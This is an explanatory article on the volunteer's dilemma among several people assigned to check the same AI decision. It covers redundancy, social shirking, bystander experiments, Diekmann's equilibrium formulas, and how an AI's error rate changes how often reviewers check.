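# The volunteer's dilemma among people assigned to check the same AI decision

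## Why a second checker should help, and why it may not

The volunteer's dilemma is a game, meaning a situation where each person's result depends on what the others choose. The group needs only one person to do a task that takes effort, and each person prefers that someone else does it. People who check AI decisions can face this dilemma. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a claim for disability benefit, and the agency sends the recommendation to two reviewers before it acts. Either reviewer can find out whether the recommendation is wrong by spending half an hour reading the medical evidence in the file. If one of them does, the other's half-hour adds little, and both know this when they decide whether to open the file.

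Reviewers also fall short for reasons that can affect someone working alone, unlike the volunteer's dilemma, which arises only when more than one person could do the check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, lists several that arise when agents work faster than people can read. For instance, reviewers come to over-trust the output or approve by reflex after too many requests.

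### The engineer's calculation

The case for a second reviewer comes from reliability engineering, where "redundancy" means having a spare that can do the job if the first part fails. If each reviewer misses one wrong recommendation in ten, and their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses one in ten of the errors that got past the first, so the pair misses one in a hundred. A third reviewer reduces that to one in a thousand. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints a passage in which the political scientist Jonathan Bendor uses the same numbers for a car with two or three separate braking circuits.

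Engineers value this multiplication both for the safety it promises and because it lets them put a number on failures too rare to observe in a laboratory. Downer (2009) makes the second point in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of how regulators certify aircraft. If two parts each fail with probability 0.0001, engineers can calculate that the system fails with probability 0.00000001 without having to test it.

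The calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that the failures are independent, and Downer collects cases where they were not. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down milliseconds apart because neither could handle a number that was too large for the software. Two reviewers who read the same file can also fail together. Suppose each reviewer still misses one in ten wrong recommendations overall, but in five of every hundred the file lacks the document needed to catch the error. The pair then misses about 5.3 in a hundred instead of one, and adding more reviewers cannot bring the figure below five. Engineers respond by building the spare differently from the original. According to Downer, experiments suggest that this helps, though by less than full independence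 would.

The other assumption is that each checker works just as hard whether or not anyone else is checking. This is trivially true of brakes, but for people it is an empirical claim, and the benefit of a second checker depends heavily on it. Suppose a reviewer misses one error in ten when working alone. If two reviewers each miss three in ten because they have a colleague, the pair misses nine in a hundred, and the agency pays a second salary for almost no improvement. If each misses four in ten, the pair misses sixteen in a hundred, which is worse than one reviewer working alone.

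### More guards, less security

The best-known argument that adding people can make a system less secure is about nuclear plants. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States moved quickly to add guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the facilities less secure through common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

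A common-mode error is a single fault that disables all the components. Sagan's example, in the excerpts that Farnam Street reprints, is the jet engine. An extra engine provides a spare, but it might also catch fire and destroy the rest. Similarly, an extra guard might be a traitor. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe how Indian officials put extra security personnel around Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 to stop an attack from outside. Two of her guards, one of them recently added, killed her.

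Overcompensation means taking more risk because a backup exists. Sagan uses it to explain the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets at first wanted to postpone the launch because cold might keep a rubber seal from closing. They changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second seal behind it, but the cold affected both seals.

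When two people read the same file, the mechanism that matters most is social shirking, in which individuals or groups become less reliable because they believe others will cover for them. Sagan thought engineers had overlooked it because of what he called a "translation problem": backup people and offices know about one another, unlike the spare parts in a machine.

Clean examples are hard to find. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) applies Sagan's point about guards to people who check designs. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside-down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspected that having so many reviewers contributed to the failure and that fewer would have had a better chance of catching the error. This is a guess, because one crash cannot show what ten reviewers would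 have found. If all the reviewers worked from the same drawings, common-mode error explains the failure equally well.

Bunn and Sagan describe a case with exactly two checkers. Nidal Hasan, a US Army major, shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood in 2009. Before the attack, two offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism task force, in San Diego and Washington, each thought the other was monitoring his emails to a foreign extremist, and neither was. This was largely a misunderstanding, made worse by poor information systems, and a phone call might have fixed it. The conduct of Hasan's superiors at the Walter Reed hospital is closer to shirking, which a phone call would not have fixed. They had heard his violent views themselves and knew he would soon transfer to another base, where he would be somebody else's problem.

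### How much do people slacken?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan in the same journal issue. He agreed that guards are unlike machine parts and gave more reasons why extra guards might help less than expected, such as overtime that leaves everyone tired. But he argued that this shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that extra guards fail to help, because there was no public data on how strong the effects are.

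He made the point with Sagan's own illustration. Sagan had supposed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each added guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every member of the force. At six guards everyone is at zero. Bunn asked what happens if each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95. Combining the individual figures by the engineer's rule gives these chances that at least one guard succeeds:

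| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

People shirk in all three columns, but the second guard helps in each, including Sagan's. Whether the force collapses or becomes nearly perfect depends on which calculation is used, and no evidence shows which is right.

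Bunn also thought that adding guards could raise effort. Guards at some American plants had said that they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of beating, and a larger force might stand and fight. This has no obvious counterpart among reviewers, who can each read a file without help. His proposal to collect data by watching how forces of different sizes perform in mock attacks carries over better. But he noted that guards know when a mock attack is under way, so the exercise is likely to hide shirking, among other things.

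Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated an organisation that hires guards to close the gap between the security it perceives and the security it wants. He added Sagan's mechanisms to the model one at a time, and the results supported two of them. Common-mode error made security fall as the guard force grew. Social shirking made the force inefficient and worsened the common-mode error. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it brought the system to a point where common-mode error could easily do damage.

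The support for social shirking is weaker than it sounds, since shirking alone did not make the system backfire. The equations in an earlier conference version by Ghaffarzadegan show why. A guard's effectiveness drops from 1 to 0.7 when the force is 1.2 times the size it needs to be, and to a minimum of 0.55 at twice that size. The model multiplies effectiveness by the number of guards. So if ten attentive guards are enough, twelve shirking guards do the work of 8.4, but twenty do the work of eleven. Because effectiveness stops falling, an organisation can always make up for shirking by adding enough guards. Ghaffarzadegan acknowledged that this result depends on effectiveness levelling off above zero. Adding up effort also suits guards, who fight side by side, better than it suits reviewers, because one careful reading of a decision is enough.

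### What one bystander does

Unlike the argument about guards and the simulation, a psychology experiment measured shirking. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) recruited 72 students at New York University for what they described as a discussion of personal problems. Each student sat alone in a room and spoke with the others over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. One speaker said he was prone to seizures, and later he seemed to have one, choking and asking for help until the sound cut off. All the voices the student heard were recordings. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

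The experimenters varied how many other people the student believed could hear the seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. Within the six minutes the experimenters waited, every student who believed they were alone reported the seizure, but only 62% of those in the largest groups did.

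These figures describe how individuals responded, not whether a real group of five would have left the victim without help, because no such group existed. Darley and Latané estimated that with the engineer's rule, treating their students as independent members of the same group. Based on the shares who had responded when the voice cut off, the rule gives the victim an 85% chance of help from one bystander, 86% from two and 84% from five. Each person is less likely to help in a larger group, which almost exactly offsets having more people who could help. Five bystanders do worse mainly on speed. Forty-five seconds into the seizure, about half of the students who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with none of those who thought four others were listening.

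The reason the students held back is less clear. They said afterwards that the other listeners had made no difference to them. Many of those who never left the room were trembling and sweating when the experimenter came in, and Darley and Latané thought these students had been stuck in indecision rather than having decided to leave the job to others. Game theory supplies a different explanation that doesn't involve panic or confusion about what is going on.

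### Free-riding between two reviewers

Free-riding means leaving a costly task to others while sharing in its benefit. Go back to the benefit claim and call the reviewers Amara and Ben. Reading the file costs half an hour, and whoever reads it always spots an error if there is one. If neither reads it, some wrong recommendations go through, and the complaints and reopened cases cost each of them five hours per file on average. Amara's expected cost depends on what both of them do:

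| | Ben reads the file | Ben skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Amara reads the file | half an hour | half an hour |
| Amara skips it | nothing | five hours |

If Amara worked alone, she would read every file, since half an hour is less than five hours. With Ben there, she should skip a file if she is sure he will read it, and read it if she is sure he won't.

In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The two obvious equilibria in this game are Amara reading while Ben skips, and the reverse. Either would suit the agency, which gets every file read once. But the reviewers have to know which one to expect. If they cannot talk, and nothing about the job marks one of them as the reader, neither has a reason to expect one over the other.

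In the remaining equilibrium, both use the same mixed strategy, which means choosing between actions at random with fixed probabilities. In practice, each only needs to skip a certain share of files without the other being able to tell which. Amara will mix only if reading and skipping lose her the same amount of time on average. Reading always takes half an hour. Skipping loses her five hours if Ben has skipped too, which averages out to half an hour when Ben skips one file in ten. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so each of them skips one file in ten, and one file in a hundred goes out unread.

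The engineer's calculation also ended at one in a hundred, but that was an improvement on one in ten. Here it is worse, because Amara alone would have read every file. Having a colleague doesn't make her better off either, since her expected loss is still half an hour per file, the same as when she did all the reading.

That result depends on reviewers either reading the file or not reading it at all. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modelled the shirking Sagan described with monitors who choose how careful to be, where more care takes more effort and everyone is penalised if an error gets through. Each added monitor makes the others less careful. Whether more errors get through depends on how quickly the effort rises with care. If the last bit of vigilance takes a great deal of effort, people relax only slightly, because that already saves them a lot, and the larger team misses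 less. If each increase in vigilance takes about the same effort, they relax much more and the larger team misses more. A reviewer who either opens the file or leaves it shut is an extreme example of the second case.

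## Identical checkers in Diekmann's 1985 game

Amara and Ben's choice is the two-person case of a game that can have any number of players. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave the game its usual form in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), and linked it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that Darley and Latané had described among bystanders.

In *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, Archetti (2009) explains the volunteer's dilemma with a story about prisoners. Everyone in a group will serve ten years unless at least one of them confesses. If that happens, anyone who confesses serves one year and the others go free. A second prisoner who confesses would therefore serve a year without helping anyone else.

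For checkers, the rules are as follows. An agency assigns n people to the same decision, and each chooses whether to check it without seeing what the others do. Checking costs c, and a single check always shows whether the decision is wrong. If nobody checks, each person loses b, which is larger than c. The costs and losses are the same for everyone. One person's loss then depends only on whether anybody else checks:

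| | Somebody else checks | Nobody else checks |
|---|---|---|
| This person checks | c | c |
| This person skips | 0 | b |

Diekmann pointed out that no choice in this game is "dominant", meaning best whatever the others do. Amara's best choice, for example, depended on Ben's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game about conflict between individual and group interests, betrayal is dominant because each player gains by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays loyal.

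### Finding the symmetric equilibrium

In a symmetric equilibrium everyone uses the same strategy. It cannot be "always check", because any one person could skip and lose nothing, or "always skip", because any one person could check and lose c instead of b. So each person skips with some probability q between 0 and 1.

As with Amara and Ben, people will mix only if checking and skipping cost them the same on average. Checking always costs c. Skipping costs b if the other n − 1 people all skip as well, and nothing otherwise. When people choose independently, the probability that all the others skip is q^(n−1), so the two choices cost the same when

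c = b × q^(n−1)

Dividing by b and taking the root gives each person's probability of skipping:

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Only one value of q works, because the expected loss from skipping climbs steadily from 0 to b as q goes from 0 to 1, and it passes c once on the way. The probability that nobody checks, P0, is the probability that all n people skip:

P0 = q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

Osborne (2004) derives the same result in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* for witnesses to a crime who would each like somebody else to phone the police. With two people, the formula for q reduces to c/b, so Amara and Ben each skip one file in ten.

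Now suppose the files are longer, so that a check takes an hour, while an unread file still costs each reviewer five hours on average. Then c/b is 0.2, and the formulas give these results:

| People assigned (n) | Chance that each person checks | Chance that nobody checks (P0) | Expected number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.089 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.134 | 1.66 |
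| 10 | 0.16 | 0.167 | 1.64 |

The formula would divide by zero for one person, so the top row is based on the fact that someone working alone always checks. Below that row, P0 rises with every added person and approaches 0.2, the value of c/b, without reaching it.

### Why the extra people don't make up for it

Each person checks less in a larger group, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the group as a whole also does worse, even though ten people who each check a little could in principle cover more than two who each check a lot.

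Osborne starts from the probability that none of a reviewer's colleagues checks, which in equilibrium equals c/b whatever the size of the group. If that probability were lower, the reviewer would do better to skip, and if it were higher, to check. With c/b at 0.2, the colleagues together leave 20% of files unread, whether there is one of them or nine. A file goes entirely unread only if the reviewer skips it too, which happens 20% of the time in a pair and 84% of the time in a group of ten. Multiplying by 0.2 gives the probability that nobody reads the file, which is 0.04 in a pair and 0.167 in a group of ten.

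Three people could match the pair's P0 of 0.04 if each skipped 34 files in a hundred. But for any one of them, the other two would then leave only about 12 in a hundred unread. Skipping would lower that person's payoff by 0.12b on average and checking would lower it by 0.2b, so each would do better to skip more. This incentive disappears only when each skips 45 in a hundred, which more than doubles P0.

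The expected number of checks per file stays near 1.6 as the group grows, but chance spreads them less evenly across files. A pair leaves 4 of every 100 files unread and never reads a file more than twice. A group of ten leaves about 17 unread and reads about 22 three or more times, and the extra readings add nothing.

Reviewers in the larger group are no better off either. Checking and skipping lead to the same average loss, and checking always means a loss of c, so everyone's expected loss is c for any n. In a pair, a reviewer loses 0.8c by reading files and 0.2c from files that nobody read. In a group of ten, a reviewer loses about 0.16c by reading and 0.84c from files that nobody read, so all the time saved on reading is spent dealing with complaints.

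Diekmann regarded this result as very poor, because a person can limit the loss to c without any strategic thinking, by checking every time. It is even worse for an organisation that bears everyone's losses, because ten reviewers together lose 10c per file, while a single reviewer would lose c.

Adding a second checker removes the certainty that someone will check the decision. P0 rises from zero, and adding more people never brings it back to zero. The second checker doesn't always increase P0 the most. When c/b is 0.2, the second adds 4 percentage points and the third adds nearly 5. The second adds the most only if c/b is above a quarter.

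The argument holds even if people feel as responsible in a crowd as they do alone. Osborne lists three explanations psychologists have given for bystanders' inaction: a larger group lowers the psychological cost of not helping, makes it more embarrassing to help when no help is needed, and makes other people's inaction look like evidence that nothing is wrong. All three change the costs or benefits of acting. In the game, the decline occurs even when c and b stay the same, but this doesn't rule out the psychological effects.

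Darley and Latané's figures suggest that the game overstates the decline in helping as groups grow. With one other listener, 38% of the students had not gone for help by the time the voice cut off. If that share reflects equilibrium play in a pair, c/b is 0.38, and the formula predicts that 21% of people in groups of five will help. The actual figure was 31%. The formula also predicts a 70% chance that at least one person in a group of five helps, while the students' behaviour implies 84%. The comparison is rough, since the students were frightened and had no practice, but it fits the wider pattern. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the predicted fall in individual effort but typically don't find the predicted fall in the group's success.

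### Cheaper checks and costlier errors

P0 depends on c and b only through their ratio. Doubling the cost of a check has the same effect as halving the loss from an unread file. How strong the effect is depends on n:

| c/b | P0 with 2 people | P0 with 5 people | P0 with 10 people | Limit in a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.077 | 0.1 |
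| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.134 | 0.167 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.5 |

In a pair, P0 is the square of c/b, so a tool that halves the time a check takes reduces the share of unread files to a quarter of its previous level. In a very large group, the same tool reduces the share only by about half. For ten reviewers to leave no more files unread than two do at a ratio of 0.2, an agency would have to lower the ratio to 0.055, by cutting the effort of a check to less than a third or more than tripling each reviewer's loss from an unread file.

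Most of the increase in risk comes from the first few people added. For a ratio of 0.3, Archetti gives P0 as 0.09 with two people, 0.26 with ten and 0.29 with fifty.

These figures assume that b stays the same as the group grows, so an unread file is as bad for each of ten reviewers as for each of two. That is reasonable if everyone has to help reopen the case, but not if the agency divides a fixed amount of blame among them. Suppose the total blame is five times as bad as doing a check, and the reviewers share it equally. A lone reviewer faces all of it and reads. Two reviewers each face half, which raises c/b from 0.2 to 0.4 and P0 to 0.16. With three, P0 is 0.46. With six, each person's share of the blame is less bad than doing a check, so nobody has a reason to read.

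The opposite happens if people care about one another's losses. Archetti is a biologist, and his main example is a group of animals that spot a predator. One alarm call protects them all, but calling is risky for the caller. Relatives share genes, so an animal that protects its relatives also helps its own genes to survive. Archetti adds this by counting each companion's loss at a fraction r of one's own. The condition for equilibrium becomes

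c = b × q^(n−1) × (1 + r(n − 1))

If r is one half, as it is for full siblings, and c/b is 0.2, P0 is about 0.018 in a pair, 0.034 in a group of five and 0.025 in a group of ten. The eventual fall occurs because a call would save more relatives in a larger group. But Archetti found that if the damage to each animal shrinks as the group grows, very large groups usually do badly again and an intermediate size is best.

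Setting r to 1 gives the behaviour that would be best for everyone if all had to follow the same rule. Diekmann considered this rule under the name "superrationality", a term from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. At a ratio of 0.2, it keeps P0 at 0.01 in a pair and only 0.013 in a group of ten, so the poor results in larger groups come from self-interest, not from the lack of a plan. But the rule is not an equilibrium, as Diekmann noted. If nine reviewers follow it, only 2 files in a hundred go unread by all nine, so a selfish tenth would lose ten times as much by checking as by skipping.

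### One person who always checks

Amara and Ben's game also had two equilibria in which one of them reads every file. With n people there are n such equilibria, one for each possible checker, and P0 is zero in all of them. No one does better by switching, because the checker would lose b instead of c, and any of the others would lose c instead of nothing.

No one should prefer the symmetric equilibrium to any of these outcomes. The person who checks loses c, which equals everyone's expected loss in the symmetric equilibrium, and the others lose nothing. Taking turns makes everyone better off, because each of the n people then loses an average of c/n per file. A manager who names a checker for each file and rotates the job among ten people therefore reduces everyone's expected loss by 90%, without paying or punishing anyone.

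Once everyone knows about the arrangement, they also have no reason to break it. In a prisoner's dilemma each player would break an agreement to stay loyal, but a checker who knows that the others will skip wants to check. This is why Diekmann concluded that the question of what a rational person should do has a definite answer only when the players can communicate freely.

As with Amara and Ben, the difficulty is choosing the person. Diekmann (1993) says in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* that these equilibria are "usually not attainable without coordination." Osborne makes the same point about people who do not differ in any way they know of. If they know of a difference, even one irrelevant to the task, a convention can settle who acts. His example is a norm that the oldest witness phones the police, which works as long as the witnesses can tell who is oldest. Reviewers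 who see only a case number and don't know who else has the file cannot use such a norm.

People who work together for a long time can coordinate without an explicit agreement. Archetti describes Florida scrub jays, which live in stable family groups and take turns watching for predators, with little overlap between one bird's watch and the next. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, acknowledge that their focus on symmetric equilibria rules out this kind of solution, in which people who meet repeatedly base their choices on what happened before. The symmetric result is therefore a better guide to reviewers whom an agency draws at random from a large pool than to colleagues who have shared a workload for years.

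The game also has intermediate equilibria. If eight people in a group of ten never check and the other two know it, those two can play as a pair. At a ratio of 0.2, they leave 4 files in a hundred unread, the same as a group of two would. None of the eight wants to start checking, since a check costs 0.2b and the expected loss from skipping is only 0.04b.

### Whether people really randomise

Critics have long objected to mixed strategies because almost nobody rolls a die to decide whether to read a file. A second difficulty is specific to equilibrium. If a person expects to do equally well by checking or skipping, they have no reason to check with probability 0.80 rather than 0.60 or 1, yet the equilibrium holds only if everyone picks the right probability.

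Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, discuss several interpretations of such a strategy and find problems with each. People sometimes randomise on purpose to influence somebody else's behaviour, as when a poker player bluffs or a tax authority chooses whom to audit, but a player in equilibrium does not randomise for that reason.

Another interpretation is that each person's choice depends on something private that has no bearing on the decision, such as mood. Osborne and Rubinstein object that people usually have reasons for what they do. They add that such behaviour would be fragile. If a manager's choices depended on what they ate for breakfast, for example, a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium.

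The game theorist John Harsanyi offered a partial solution to this problem in 1973. Suppose the effort of checking varies slightly from day to day, and each reviewer knows only their own effort that day. Each then reads the file when the effort is below some threshold and skips it otherwise. Nobody randomises, and each reviewer has a good reason for every choice, but colleagues who can't see that day's effort are as uncertain as before about what the reviewer will do. When the variations are small, the shares of reading and skipping are close to those in the mixed equilibrium.

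Osborne gives another interpretation, which suits a large pool of reviewers. Perhaps 80% of them always read their files and 20% never do, and the agency pairs them at random. Any given file then has a 4% chance of going to two people who never read, the same as if every reviewer independently skipped each file with a probability of 20%. This also suggests how the right proportion could arise without anyone calculating it. If more than 20% of the pool skips, skippers do worse on average than readers, and some of them should start reading. If fewer than 20% skip, readers do worse, and some of them should stop.

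A fixed pair has no such protection. Suppose Amara notices that Ben has begun to skip slightly more than one file in ten. Reading every file is now the better choice for her. If she does that and Ben notices, he can stop reading altogether. They are then in one of the equilibria in which one person reads every file and the other reads none. They may reach it without discussing it, and Amara may be annoyed. The shift requires that each can see how often the other reads, which an agency may not allow.

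Finally, the probabilities can describe what people believe about their colleagues instead of what anyone does. Each reviewer makes a definite choice, but the others are unsure what it will be. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this version predicts very little. A reviewer who believes that a colleague skips 20% of files may either read or skip, since both have the same expected payoff. The theory would therefore be consistent with a pair that reads every file and with one that reads none.

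There is evidence that many people deliberately vary their choices. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave 84 people in a laboratory the same choice twenty times at once and paid them for one decision picked at random. The problems included bets and two-player games. Of the participants, 52% varied their answers in all four types of problem, and 17% never did. Many varied their answers even when one bet was clearly better than the other. In the games, the experimenters counted people as varying their answers only if they still did so after a hint about the opponent's move that should have broken any tie.

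This counters the claim that people don't randomise, but it gives the equilibrium only limited support. In theory, people should randomise only when they are indifferent between the options, and these people did so even when they were not. They did choose an option more often as its expected value rose, which would move a group of reviewers in the predicted direction, though not necessarily to the exact probabilities.

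The volunteer's dilemma can still apply if individuals don't randomise, because its predictions concern how often people check and how often a group fails. Diekmann made this point in 1993, when he admitted that he did not know whether the people in his experiments had used mixed strategies. An experimenter can compare the share who skip with the predicted share without knowing how any individual decided.

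### When one check is not enough

Some tasks need more than one volunteer. An agency might refuse to overturn an AI recommendation unless at least two reviewers have read the file. Nöldeke and Peña analysed games of this type, in which at least k of n people must contribute and contributors bear the cost even if too few others join them.

One person's contribution makes a difference only if exactly k − 1 of the others contribute. With fewer, the task fails anyway, and with more, it succeeds anyway. In a symmetric equilibrium where people mix, the probability of making that difference must equal c/b. If two readings are necessary and each person reads with probability p, the condition is

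(n − 1) × p × (1 − p)^(n−2) = c/b

When c/b is low enough, two values of p satisfy this. Nobody reading is also always an equilibrium, because a single reading achieves nothing. Nöldeke and Peña focus on the equilibrium with the highest p, which is the best symmetric equilibrium for everyone. They prove that in this equilibrium, as the group grows, each person becomes less likely to contribute and the group becomes less likely to succeed. Each person's expected payoff also falls, whereas in the one-volunteer game it stays constant.

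At a ratio of 0.2, a file gets fewer than two readings about 3.5% of the time with three reviewers, 9% with four and 21% with ten. With exactly two reviewers, both reading every file is an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium every file gets two readings. As in the one-volunteer game, success is no longer certain once the agency adds one more reviewer than it needs.

When more people must contribute, cooperation can collapse suddenly as the group grows. In an example where six people must contribute and c/b is 0.2, Nöldeke and Peña found that groups of up to 22 can sustain some cooperation, but in a group of 23 the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

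The fall in individual effort depends on the required number of contributors staying fixed as the group grows. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) instead fixes the number of people who may shirk. If the cost is low enough for cooperation to survive, each person then becomes more likely to contribute as the group grows, although the expected payoff still falls and the chance of success can rise or fall. At a ratio of 0.2, requiring at least nine of ten reviewers to read each file can sustain an equilibrium in which each reads about 97% of files. The agency then pays for almost ten readings per file, compared with about 1.6 when one reading is enough.

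## A panel of people reviewing an AI system's decisions

Diekmann's game takes b, the loss from an unchecked decision, as given. When an AI system makes the decisions, b depends on the system's error rate e, the share of its decisions that are wrong, and on L, what each reviewer loses when a wrong decision goes through. An unread file causes a loss only if the decision is wrong, so the average loss from leaving one unread is b = eL. For example, if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and Amara and Ben each lose 100 hours to complaints and reopened cases whenever a wrong decision goes through, then each of them loses an average of five hours per unread file.

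The algebra below applies Diekmann's formula to this situation and is not a published result. It keeps his assumptions that the reviewers are identical, choose independently and cannot arrange who reads what.

### When the AI makes fewer errors

With eL in place of b, the chance that nobody checks is (c/(eL))^(n/(n−1)). An unread file matters only if the decision is wrong, so multiplying by e gives the undetected error rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong and go through:

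undetected error rate = e × (c/(eL))^(n/(n−1))

This holds as long as eL is larger than c. Otherwise a check costs at least as much as it saves, nobody reads anything, and every error goes through. If a check takes one hour and L is 100 hours, that happens when the AI is wrong 1% of the time or less. The undetected error rates are:

| AI's error rate | 1 reviewer | 2 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
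|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.56% | 0.77% |
| 5% | 0 | 0.2% | 0.67% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 0 | 0.5% | 0.84% | 0.93% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With two or more reviewers, making the AI more accurate increases the number of errors that get through, until the AI is so accurate that nobody checks it. With two reviewers, halving the AI's error rate doubles the rate of undetected errors. The AI makes half as many errors, but each reviewer has half as much reason to read a file, so each skips twice as many files and both skip the same file four times as often.

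The AI has to improve a great deal to make up for this. When it is wrong 10% of the time, a pair of reviewers misses errors in 0.1% of decisions. The pair and the AI together will not do better than that until the AI alone is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, a hundredfold drop in its error rate. In a very large panel, the undetected error rate is close to c/L, or 1% here, for any AI that is wrong more than 1% of the time.

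The reviewers gain nothing from the better AI either, as long as it is still worth checking. At an error rate of 10%, each member of a pair spends an average of 54 minutes per file on reading and 6 minutes on the consequences of missed errors. At 2%, each spends an average of 30 minutes on reading and 30 minutes on the consequences. The total is an hour in both cases, but five times as many claimants receive a wrong decision at the 2% error rate, and L does not include their losses.

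An automatic screen placed before the human reviewers has the same effect as a more accurate AI. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) describes a screen for AI-generated solutions to scientific problems. One component flags possible errors and another checks whether each is real and serious, so that experts spend less time on invalid solutions. Suppose an agency adds a screen that catches and corrects 80% of the AI's errors, cutting the error rate that reviewers face from 10% to 2%. If a pair of reviewers knows this, the undetected error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is worse than having no screen. The risk is smaller in the paper's setting, where valid solutions are rare. If half of the solutions that pass the screen are still wrong, experts have plenty of reason to read them.

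If reviewers can tell which files are risky, the formula applies to each type separately. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of complicated claims and 2% of simple ones, and the agency receives equal numbers of both. A pair of reviewers will then let through five times as many errors on simple claims as on complicated ones, because both reviewers are more likely to leave the simple claims unopened.

### An AI reviewer that knew the error rate

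Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested how the error rate affects checking, with the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. The model received short financial briefs drafted by another AI. Each brief had nine figures about three companies, and in some briefs Lijo had altered one figure. The reviewer could look up lines of the companies' official filings one at a time, and checking all nine figures took nine lookups.

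Under the reviewer's instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client counted as 10 hours (600 minutes). A full check counted as 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if the drafting AI was wrong more than 4.5% of the time. This threshold is c/L in the notation above.

In 120 of the reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. At 2%, the reviewer made no lookups in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, where checking and skipping were nearly equally worthwhile, it looked up every line in 54% of reviews. At 10% and above, it always looked up every line. These results are close to what the formula gives for one reviewer.

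Lijo had predicted that reviewers would check a little when errors were rare and more when they were common, because his model treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error grows with the time spent. The average number of lookups did rise smoothly, but 96% of individual reviews involved either no lookups or all nine. Reviewers were making the same either-or choice as in the volunteer's dilemma, although it was not quite the best policy here. A single lookup caught about a third of the errors, and Lijo estimated that at an error rate of 5% it would have saved about four minutes per draft compared with doing none or all nine.

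The experiment could not properly test another of his predictions. In his model, a reviewer who checks optimally lets the same share of all drafts go out with an error however accurate the AI is, as long as checking is worthwhile. But a full check of nine lookups caught every error. The 2% condition also had no altered drafts and the 5% condition had only one, too few to show what happens when errors are rare.

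Each draft had only one reviewer, so the results support the threshold but don't test free-riding. If a second reviewer with the same costs had also received every draft, the formula predicts that about 0.7% of briefs would have gone out with an error at an error rate of 30%, and about 2% at an error rate of 10%, whereas the lone reviewer let none through at either rate. It is also unclear how far the threshold applies to people, because the model's instructions stated the costs and it may simply have done the arithmetic.

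Some evidence suggests that people respond in the same direction. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modelled how human effort falls as an AI becomes more accurate, and studied recruiters who assessed résumés with an AI's help. According to Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, were more alert and critical.

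### Reviewers who miss errors

The assumption so far has been that anyone who reads a file spots any error in it. Panels look much better without this assumption. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that a person who checks a wrong decision notices the error. A check now helps only if the decision is wrong, the checker notices, and everyone else has missed it.

Suppose all the other reviewers check. The chance that they all miss a given error is (1 − d)^(n−1), so one more check saves an average of deL × (1 − d)^(n−1). If this is more than c, everyone reads every file. In other words, everyone checks as long as

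(1 − d)^(n−1) > c/(deL)

In larger panels the left-hand side is smaller, because colleagues are more likely to have caught the error already. Once it falls below c/(deL), reviewers begin to skip files. They skip just enough that the chance of all n − 1 colleagues missing an error, by skipping the file or by reading it and failing to notice, equals c/(deL). Including the last reviewer gives M, the miss probability, which is the chance that a wrong decision gets past the whole panel:

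M = (c/(deL))^(n/(n−1))

If d is 1, this is the formula for P0 again. Now suppose that c is 5, eL is 100 and reviewers notice 70% of the errors in the files they read:

| Reviewers | Share of files each one reads | Chance that a wrong decision passes (M) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.027 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.030 |
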